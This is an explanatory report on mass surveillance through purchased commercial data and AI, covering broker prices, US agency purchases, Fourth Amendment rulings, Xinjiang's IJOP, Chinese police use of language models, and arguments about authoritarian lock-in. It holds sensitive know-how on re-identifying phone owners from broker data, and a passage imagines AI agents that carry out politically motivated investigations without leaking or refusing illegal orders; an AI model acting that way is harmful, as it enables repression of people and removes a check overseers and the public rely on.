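It takes little to identify a phone's owner from commercial data. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercial records from the dating app Grindr to find a phone that regularly appeared at the home and office of Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference, who then resigned. This method can fail where several people share a house and a workplace. Brokers have also had fewer device identifiers since 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before reading them. They can use the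 internet address and phone model instead, but these identify a device less reliably.

### What is for sale, and for how much

Few brokers publish prices, so most known figures come from people who posed as customers, from leaked price lists or from lawsuits. The FTC described Kochava's location feed when it sued the company in 2022. Reporters at Vice bought the clinic data and obtained the number-plate price. The figure for named profiles comes from *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), for which researchers at Duke University bought thousands of records.

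| What the buyer gets | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a feed of phone locations | Kochava | $25,000 |
| A week of grouped data on visitors to over 600 Planned Parenthood clinics | SafeGraph | about $160 |
| A named profile of a member of the armed forces | Several US brokers | $0.12 to $0.32 each |
| Past sightings of one number plate | Digital Recognition Network | $20 |
| Access to files on people's addresses, relatives and vehicles, for US immigration officers | LexisNexis | up to $22.1 million over five years |

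A free sample of Kochava's feed covered more than 61 million devices. If the paid feed covered as many, each device cost about 0.04 cents. By comparison, Bankston and Soltani found a phone company charging $30 for 28 days of one suspect's location. The number-plate price is at the other extreme. It suits a private detective with one target, but a file on every car in a country would be prohibitively expensive at that rate, so a government would negotiate access to the whole database.

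The Duke researchers' profiles could include health conditions, finances and religion as well as names and home addresses. Some brokers asked buyers for little proof of identity, even when the request came from an Asian web domain. At the same prices, one profile of each of 340 million Americans would cost $41 million to $109 million, and bulk discounts would lower that figure. Having AI compile the files would cost $23 million to $1 billion, so the data might not be the main expense. But a profile describes a person at one point in time and doesn't include a location history, and no broker covers everyone equally well.

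Shopping records come from loyalty cards, online stores and warranty forms. A 2014 FTC report on nine data brokers found that one held data on 1.4 billion consumer transactions and another had 3,000 labels, such as an interest or an income band, for nearly every American consumer. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* also lists insurance claims, medical bills and airline passenger records among the data federal agents can buy. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, several branches of the US military have reportedly paid for access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing history and message contents.

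### What American agencies have bought

ODNI (2022), the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, commissioned and later partly declassified a report on their use of "commercially available information", the government's term for data that anyone can buy. According to CBS News, the report found that the agencies routinely bought or otherwise obtained "a significant amount" of this data about Americans. Baumohl (2023) points out in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* that the agencies did not know how much they collected, what types of data it included, or what they were doing with it. Nextgov's *Spy agencies acquire commercial data with little coordination and few controls* (2023) reports that 18 agencies were buying such data with few restrictions.

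Poor coordination between agencies gave some accidental protection, since an analyst in one could not easily search data another had bought. Contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2025) describe ODNI's plan to remove this barrier with a single web portal that would give spy agencies access to commercial data, including locations from mobile advertising. Some of the data was of a kind that ODNI itself said could be "misused to cause substantial harm, embarrassment, and inconvenience" to Americans.

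The public has learned about military purchases mainly through the press and members of Congress. Special Operations Command bought location data that came from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to a 2020 Motherboard investigation that Just Security cites. The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

Police and immigration agencies also buy data. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute that campaigns against the practice, lists the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the tax authority among the agencies that have reportedly bought location data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. The news site 404 Media identified the seller as Penlink, the company behind the CoAnalyst assistant. An inspector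 general found that ICE, the Secret Service and the border agency had earlier bought phone locations without following their own department's privacy rules, and more than 70 Democrats in Congress have since asked for a new inquiry, FedScoop reports.

In March 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau had once bought location data derived from advertising for a pilot project but was no longer doing so. On 18 March 2026, his successor, Kash Patel, confirmed to the same committee that the FBI had resumed bulk purchases, according to Nott's *The Constitution for Sale*.

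Nobody outside the government knows how much it spends on these purchases in total. In a presentation published by California's privacy agency, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) give a best estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions". Even the lower figure would exceed the $109 million that a profile of every American would cost at the Duke researchers' highest price, although agencies also spend the money on foreign data and software.

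ODNI published its first public report on the intelligence agencies' data purchases in September 2026. It includes statistics on how much sensitive data they buy, some of the uses and some of the spending. Sherman (2026), who led the Duke purchases, argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report widened the transparency gap between the spy agencies and the rest of the government, because federal law enforcement publishes nothing comparable. The report does not cover ICE or the border agency, which are outside the intelligence community but can act on a location record by making an arrest. Outsiders still can't find out how many Americans' records these two agencies hold, which brokers supplied them, or how many arrests began with a purchase.

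### When is obtaining a record a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to search. Whether they need one for records that a company holds depends on a line of cases from the 1970s to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

The legal analysis starts with the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Under this doctrine, Prewitt gave up his protection when he let the weather app access his location.

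The mosaic theory grew out of the case in which police tracked a suspect's car for 28 days. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that collecting all those movements was a search, even though anyone could have watched each trip, because a month of movements reveals things no single trip does. Five Supreme Court justices accepted something close to this in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but the Court decided the case on the ground that police had physically attached the tracker.

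In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), law professor Orin Kerr urged courts to reject the theory. Judges had always examined police conduct one step at a time and asked whether each step was a search. If many steps that are not searches can add up to one, an officer needs to know how many are too many, whether camera surveillance and phone tracking count towards the same total, and whether two agencies' records combine. It is also unclear when an officer should seek a warrant, since there is no mosaic on the first day. Kerr thought legislatures were better placed to draw such lines. Most of these questions are hard to answer, and the one about combining techniques applies directly to data fusion.

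In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone-mast records from the phone company. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because phone-mast records reveal far more than cheques do, and because people can hardly avoid producing such records. The Court left open whether police would need a warrant for records covering a shorter period.

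Okello Chatrie's case involved a shorter period, two hours. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of it. Google had first received such a demand in 2016, and by 2020 it was getting more than 11,000 a year. In this case, Google gave police data without names on 19 devices, then more data on nine of them, and finally identified three users, including Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data reveal little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service.

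On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the quantity of information. Two hours of location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and police could pick those hours from a database that records a phone's location about every two minutes. She also wrote that Chatrie had not really shared his movements, because Google's prompts did not explain how often it would log his location or that police might get the data. Justice Alito, who had praised the practical protections of privacy in 2012, dissented. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips with the customer's agreement and may be asked for it. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

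Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* treats *Chatrie* as a modest extension of *Carpenter*, while Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, rank it among the century's most important Fourth Amendment rulings. Both can be right about location data. The ruling's reasoning is less useful for fused data than it first seems, because the Court protected location records from the first minute and so did not need to say when unprotected records add up to a search. Hanna Orlik's hospital page, forum posts and running routes were all public. If an American agency joined such sources, *Chatrie* would not clearly require a warrant, and a court would have to address Kerr's questions before imposing one.

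### Does paying avoid the warrant?

In both phone cases, police compelled a company to hand over records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) notes that neither ruling decided whether buying the same kind of records from a broker is a search. *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) reports that most government bodies that have considered the question think it is not, though some disagree.

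Critics call this the data broker loophole. If police want to know where Prewitt was on Saturday, they need a warrant to demand the answer from his phone company. They believe they can buy the same information without any legal process from a broker that got it from his weather app. The Stored Communications Act has a similar gap. As Bowman and Dwyer explain, it restricts what certain kinds of service provider may disclose to police without legal process, and a broker is usually not one of them.

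The government replies that buying data compels nobody. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, argues that the FBI should use whatever is commercially available, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people, Patel says* (2026). Older cases support this position by allowing police to look into a garden from an aircraft or go through rubbish left at the kerb without a warrant, because any member of the public could do the same. Banning only government purchases would also leave the data on sale to insurers, stalkers and foreign spies.

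The comparison with rubbish is weaker than it looks because hardly any member of the public buys a location feed, and some companies sell tracking tools only to police and security agencies. The government can now sometimes buy data that the public may not. For example, when the FTC barred Gravy Analytics and Venntel from selling sensitive location data, it made an exception for limited national security and law enforcement purposes.

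Both sides can quote *Chatrie*. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which suits the government. But she also wrote that phone users do not share information that "can be freely passed on to the government" merely by doing ordinary things with their phones, which surely include using a weather app. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for a different reason, regards the records as the user's own property, like a car left with a valet. That would seem to cover purchases too, but Gorsuch relied on Chatrie's right under Google's terms to edit, export and delete his data, and Prewitt has no such agreement with a broker he has never heard of.

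Critics of the purchases therefore have the stronger argument about what the data reveals, but precedent favors the government. Courts may take years to settle the question, because a defendant can challenge only a purchase he knows about, and an agency that uses bought data as a tip and then gathers other evidence may never mention it. Congress has considered a ban but not passed one. Meanwhile, the main change to Google's records came from the company itself, which moved them onto users' own phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but the move did not affect the records brokers hold.

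### Where the state need not pay, and where it is not supposed to

China's government has less need for a loophole. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and its real-name rules tie phone numbers and online accounts to official identities, so the police seldom need to work out whose phone they are looking at. The state pays little for the data beyond storage and officials' time. China does restrict what companies collect, and the US Supreme Court mentions in *Chatrie* that gathering Google's kind of location history is illegal there, but these restrictions limit the police far less than they limit companies. In 2024 Wired reported that insiders at Chinese agencies and companies were selling citizens' records to anyone who asked on the messaging service Telegram.

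European law generally requires valid consent before a company can trade someone's location for advertising, but the trade continues. The Irish council counted 376 broadcasts a day for a European, compared with 747 for an American. European intelligence services buy the data. *Governance of Data Purchases by European Intelligence Agencies*, from the Berlin think tank interface, proposes that oversight bodies regularly check the logs of these purchases and publish as much about them as the law allows. It also warns that foreign adversaries can get the same datasets. In 2024 reporters from netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk asked an American broker for a sample and received 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany for free. Some of the phones regularly visited military and intelligence sites, and the reporters could trace them to their owners' homes.

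## Which governments already fuse data with AI, and what has changed?

Governments were joining records about whole populations before language models could help. The best-documented system, in the Xinjiang region of China, ran in 2017 on software that matched files and applied fixed rules. Since early 2025, Chinese police and prisons and American immigration agents have added language models, mostly to summarize, translate, draft and search. Published evidence does not yet show a language model compiling files on everyone in a country, and some of the most serious known harm came from the older software.

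The evidence varies in quality. A contract shows that an agency paid for a system but not that it works. A leaked document or court record can show what officials did with it. Police announcements and suppliers' sales pitches are weaker evidence, because police and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate.

### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to gather records on residents and choose whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2019) worked out what it does by reverse-engineering the mobile app that connects officers to it. The region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims then lived under heavy police control, and credible estimates cited by Human Rights Watch put up to one million people in "political education" camps.

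The platform combines forms that officers fill in on people's height, car, relatives and religious practice with data on their movements from checkpoints, cameras and phone records. It then applies rules that trigger an alert if, for example, someone uses more electricity than usual, carries a phone registered to another person or leaves their home district without permission. An officer has to investigate the alert.

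None of this requires software that understands language, because electricity readings and phone registrations already come in columns, as the Cambridge voter list did. When the program needed a fact that no file contained, an official visited the home and typed it in, so officials still did much of the work of joining the data.

According to a leaked internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

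Some of them were probably there by mistake, even by the government's own standards. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of the platform misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question, which removed the chance for an officer to catch a linkage error by checking the match.

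Residents adapted where they could. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from a Muslim minority, used to pretend outside her own police precinct that she had forgotten her identity card and act like a wealthy student from the Han majority. One day in 2019 she forgot to pretend, scanned her card at a shopping-mall checkpoint and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside.

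The rest of China had plenty of surveillance equipment but less success in connecting it. ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found that coordination between surveillance systems was "partial at best". *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a newer study by the American research group C4ADS, which covers about 346,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The targets listed in these records include "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and people who went abroad and did not return. The records also mention an alarm for identifying anyone who is not Han.

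Smaller local governments buy such systems too. One county in south-western China paid $200,000 for a platform to analyse people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations", according to procurement documents cited in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025). HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a leak about a platform built for police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, to track foreign nationals. Neither platform needed a language model, because locations and travel records are structured data.

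### Language models in Chinese policing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that can reason through a problem in steps. A police force can run it on its own servers without sending records to anyone. Within weeks, local authorities began announcing that they were using it. Ryan and colleagues collected many of these announcements, including the four below.

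| Body | Data joined | Work given to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou's "City Brain", which runs city services | City data, not itemized | Helping to process it |
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | Camera feeds, networked sensors and other data | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers |
| Fujian's prison administration | Prisoners' traits, communications, family background and risk assessments | Building a "knowledge graph" of prisoners to predict trends and suggest how to manage them |
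| A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | Files, records of conversations and behaviour | Profiling each inmate, writing a correction plan and warning of mood swings |

Prisons and the rehabilitation centre are the clearest examples of AI doing work that older software could not, because records of conversations are free text, which staff used to have to read. But inmates are a captive population with extensive files, and the institutions described their own systems, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a city.

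Cheung and Lau (2025) give a more sober account in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, based on Chinese police journals and procurement notices. They found that most police applications were still pilots, that officers used DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and that local police bureaus remained extraordinarily labour-intensive. Their source for the last two findings is a 2024 book by Minxin Pei, which is good evidence of how police worked before DeepSeek's model arrived but cannot show how they have used it since. In December 2025, Ryan and colleagues similarly described generative AI in city surveillance as at a relatively early stage.

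The police also claim benefits that predate language models. In 2020 a Ministry of Public Security newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes, which face recognition and a dispatch system can achieve without a language model. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, uses its own City Brain for rubbish collection, parking and public order, and a 2019 press report said the system shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police.

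Newer models may change camera surveillance the most. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarizes a May 2026 Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people in the industry. The older network could recognize a particular face or number plate. Local authorities are now fitting millions of old cameras with computer vision and language models that analyse behaviour and try to predict unrest. Previously, if anyone did this work, it was a person watching a screen. The documents show that authorities are buying these upgrades, but not that the predictions are accurate.

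Much of the evidence on predictive policing is weaker still. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that flags an incident as it begins and reviews footage of any incidents it missed. Institutions across China have proposed variations that would also use satellite images, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. These are plans, and a patent does not require a working product.

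China also uses fused data in criminal cases. Shanghai's 206 System, which the Chinese company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access found that it draws on more than 50 variables when advising on arrest, bail or detention, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the recommendation but withheld the data, the model and its accuracy, so a defendant whose record contained somebody else's debts would have had no way to find out. By October 2024 iFlyTek had also installed its language model, Spark, in 89 judicial bodies. Ryan and colleagues infer that the 206 System probably works alongside Shanghai's newer language models.

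Language still limits what the Chinese government can monitor. DeepSeek and most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian too poorly for this work, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The government is therefore paying for models that can analyse public sentiment in text, audio and video in those languages, and is already testing some of them. If they work, they will replace scarce staff who can follow a Uyghur conversation. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), Lopez argues that only AI could supply the labour to enforce the law, which took effect in mid-2026 and reaches into classrooms and homes. That is a reasonable inference from the law's breadth, but not evidence that anyone has enforced it that way.

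AI may be partly a way for China's central leadership to get around its own bureaucracy. In a RAND report, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented agencies that carry it out. AI platforms give the leadership a better view of those agencies without changing them. On this account, AI eases the coordination problem that ChinaFile found in 2020 but does not solve it, and may create new vulnerabilities.

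### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI can see some of this work because people in China have used ChatGPT to plan, describe and debug surveillance tools. Its reports provide unusually direct evidence of what those users wanted but little evidence of what any government deployed, since the tools ran elsewhere.

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that the users wrote prompts in Chinese, during mainland business hours and apparently by hand. They had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the product collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join demonstrations about human rights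 in China.

OpenAI could not verify the claim in the pitches that the results went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The users also uploaded screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities and asked the model to translate and analyse them.

One account used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. The model most often specified in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta that can run on an ordinary gaming computer. Older monitoring software could search for listed words such as "demonstration". A language model can also recognize a call to gather outside a consulate that never uses the word, in any of several languages. Banning the accounts ended their access to ChatGPT but could not disable copies of Llama on other people's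 computers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a case closer to data fusion. A user probably connected to a government body asked only for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people they had classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built it. Matching bookings to a police list would not need a language model, as IJOP had shown years earlier.

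Among other users, one asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organizers.

The most detailed evidence of a working operation comes from one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes status reports that this user asked ChatGPT to polish. The reports covered "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and silence critics at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams used AI to monitor and profile targets and to translate and write posts. They said they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's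 Qwen2.5 on their own computers.

OpenAI checked some of the claims against the public internet and found that a fake obituary for a living dissident had spread in 2023 and that the hashtags from a campaign against a Japanese politician existed. OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used. If the staffing figures are right, AI had not yet replaced many people in this work. One report describes the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but does not explain how police connected her to it.

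### American records and immigration enforcement

The United States has long kept records about its residents in separate agencies, partly because the law requires it. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what one agency may pass to another, and tax records have stricter protection. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate "information silos". It told agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records, to remove obstacles to sharing them between agencies, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated benefit was finding waste, fraud and overpayments, which often show up only when someone compares two agencies' files.

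Immigration enforcement became the most contested use. In April 2025 the tax authority, the IRS, agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under investigation. ICE then submitted the names of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them, fewer than 4%. Here too, most of the people searched for had no match in the data.

Courts have disagreed about how far such sharing may go:

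| Records | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Social Security | In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency see them while a lawsuit continued |
| Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | In August 2025 a judge barred immigration authorities from using data from the states that had sued; in December he allowed basic details such as addresses |
| Tax | In November 2025 a judge blocked the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE under its new policy; in February 2026 an appeals court hearing a separate case declined to stop the agreement |

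The law requires an agency that asks the IRS for a taxpayer's address to supply one itself, which helps confirm that both agencies' records refer to the same person. In February 2026 the judge in the tax case found that the IRS had broken this law about 42,695 times by accepting matches and releasing addresses when ICE had not supplied a proper one.

Palantir, an American company that has built ICE's case-management system since 2014, is the agency's main supplier of software for joining records. In April 2025 ICE added a contract of about $30 million for a new platform, ImmigrationOS. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) quotes 404 Media's description of ELITE, the tool that has drawn the most attention. ELITE reportedly shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the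 person's current address. 404 Media based its account on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. It reported that the addresses came from the federal health department, among other sources.

Record-linkage programs have done this kind of address mapping and scoring for decades. Outsiders can't tell how often the scores are right, as with the percentages on Penlink's sample screens. A wrong score can send officers to an address where someone else now lives.

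Language models have a smaller documented role. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 public inventory of its AI uses lists a Palantir service that translates tips from the public and summarizes them with commercial language models. The service is meant to help ICE staff, who previously read each tip in full, find urgent ones sooner. A poor summary could as easily lead staff to overlook a tip as to prioritize it.

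Press reports and court evidence differ on the role of AI in the programme known as "catch and revoke". Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites reports from early 2025 that the US government would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and cancel visas. At a trial that July, an official of ICE's investigative arm testified that a team of analysts had worked through some 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists critics of Israel. In September the judge ruled that the government's policy of targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. However, the trial evidence pointed to human analysts and a ready-made list, so the case is not proof of what AI can do.

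Epstein, a lawyer at the ACLU of Massachusetts, argues that with automation, the government is no longer limited by the size of its staff. That may become true of reading and sorting records, but arrests are still limited by staffing, and in January 2026 the department announced that ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000.

Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agents combining purchased data, AI-run fake accounts, face recognition and number-plate cameras to read protest organizers' messages and prepare for mass arrests before the protest begins. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology already exists and is in wide use. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), reporter Sam Biddle adds that agencies can now buy capabilities that only spy agencies once had. The separate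 tools do exist, but nobody has yet published a contract, leak or court record showing one American agency using all of them together against protesters.

### Britain's intelligence agencies

British agencies began fusing data well before current AI. They hold bulk personal datasets, which are files on large numbers of people, and have acknowledged that most of those people are not suspected of anything. The Intercept (2016) reported on documents about the opaque rules for using these files. Privacy International, the campaign group that obtained the documents, said the files could include medical records, financial data and petitions a person had signed.

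MI5, the domestic security service, first told Privacy International that it held no information about the group. It later admitted that it had selected data on the group for analysis during investigations and stored it with no date for review or deletion, The Canary reported. MI5 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, also held data on the group in their bulk datasets while the rules governing those datasets were unlawful, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, probably did too.

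It is much less certain what the agencies now do with AI. Privacy International tried to find out, and concluded on 3 November 2026 that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It said the software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The group relied on leaks, procurement notices and official statements and says it had to read between the lines, so its conclusions are mostly inference. It has also campaigned against these agencies for years.

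In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 said that their agencies used AI to summarize, to generate ideas and to find important information "in a sea of data". A language model could plausibly do this work, which analysts did until recently. The British government has allocated £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in security technology, which may include AI. It also contracted with Amazon to host its intelligence agencies' data, according to a 2021 Financial Times report. None of this shows which datasets the models read or whether an analyst checks the results.

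Agencies say that fusing data with AI helps them find connections that people miss. RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepted that claim in a study based on interviews across the security community. Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency, recalls that the agency collected far more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked what its mass collection had achieved, the agency could point only to one $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab. If it found so little because it had too few analysts, AI could make the same data far more useful. But the data may have contained little about terrorism, in which case AI would mainly produce more false leads.

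Brian Leveson, the judge who oversees how British agencies use their surveillance powers, has warned that AI could let investigations cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", Computer Weekly reports. The public seems less worried. In a poll of 3,554 adults that Computer Weekly also describes, more people supported than opposed a national security agency processing data, even identifiable medical records.

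### Russia's metro cameras

Secrecy is a problem in other countries too, and sometimes only a lawsuit reveals that police used such a system. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, American number-plate cameras and Sfera, a Russian surveillance system. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies share the features that enable repression, in different mixtures, although they had expected sharp differences. These features include official records used for political punishment and human checks that users ignore.

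Russia's use of face recognition is unusually well documented in a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, worked out who he was and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. Police had combined a social media post, an identity record and, by his account, live metro cameras.

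In 2023 the European court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had never admitted to using face recognition, but the judges inferred that it had because they could see no other explanation for how quickly he had been identified. They also noted that Russian law did not require the police to keep any record of using the technology.

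## Could cheap surveillance make authoritarian rule permanent?

In Xinjiang and Moscow, software told police whom to look for, but officers still had to go and find them. Several writers fear that AI will take over much of this human work, and that a government equipped with it might never lose power. The outcome they fear is authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes so secure that neither revolt, elite defection nor reform can end it. The argument has four premises:

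1. An autocracy needs many people to watch the population and to carry out its orders, and it cannot always find enough who are able and willing.
2. AI can do much of this work, so the ruler depends on fewer people.
3. Cheap files on everyone let the regime find its opponents early and stop them before they organize.
4. Nothing else is then likely to bring the regime down.

These premises could support the claim that repression becomes cheaper, that regimes last longer, or that they become permanent. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, a government that spends less on informers can still lose power after losing a war.

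### Where the argument comes from

*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) in a book on global catastrophic risks, makes an early version of the argument. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell in a war after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental, and his answer focuses on succession. A regime that shields its future leaders from freer countries falls behind those countries, while one that exposes them risks leaders who stop believing in the system.

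Caplan therefore worried most about technology that would ease succession and about moves towards world government, which would leave no freer rivals. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, while admitting that this involved guesswork.

Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, argues that foreign competition, internal resistance and succession have limited past totalitarian regimes, and that AI could weaken all three limits. AI could give a regime a military and economic lead, help it suppress dissent, and preserve its ideology in a system that outlives the regime's founders. Clare still considers stable totalitarianism unlikely.

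In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that human enforcers restrain today's autocracies because many of them will not do the worst things a ruler might ask, and that AI would remove this restraint. He adds that a powerful model could read a country's communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government even if they never say so, and detect disloyalty as it forms. By "powerful" he means a model that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies.

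Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinions, thinks that much less would be enough. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the American tax authority. The agency's leaders could then open investigations into their political enemies with a workforce that "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order". Even a well-behaved agent might not notice the abuse, because it sees only the file in front of it, whereas a human auditor who reads the news may realize why a certain name is on the list. Barak thinks current models can already do much of this work, or nearly can.

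### Does AI replace the people?

China shows that a government wanting mass surveillance can find the people to do it without AI. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei calls the Chinese approach preventive repression, meaning that the state acts before something happens rather than cracking down afterwards. In *The Sentinel State*, he argues that this approach depends less on facial recognition and location tracking than on the party's human networks. If Pei is right, AI would change less in China than in autocracies that lack such a party and have never had enough people to watch everybody.

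AI seems to save some police labour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers one year after buying facial-recognition software, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is consistent with software replacing officers who watch people, but it does not show that software can replace those who make arrests. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that autonomous weapons might eventually give one person control of a whole army, which would reduce a ruler's dependence on others much more than surveillance can.

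### Does early identification stop protest?

A dictator has trouble learning who opposes him, because opponents have good reason to hide it. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, calls this the dictator's information problem. A ruler who cannot tell friends from enemies has to buy off the whole population, for example with public services. If he can identify the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

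Xu tested this by comparing how Chinese counties changed after they acquired digital surveillance systems with how other counties changed over the same period. Arrests of political activists rose and governments provided fewer public goods, as the theory predicts. The decline in public goods also hurt people who had never opposed the government. Spending on public security rose too. Surveillance may therefore have made each opponent cheaper to find without making repression cheaper overall, because local governments used it to repress more.

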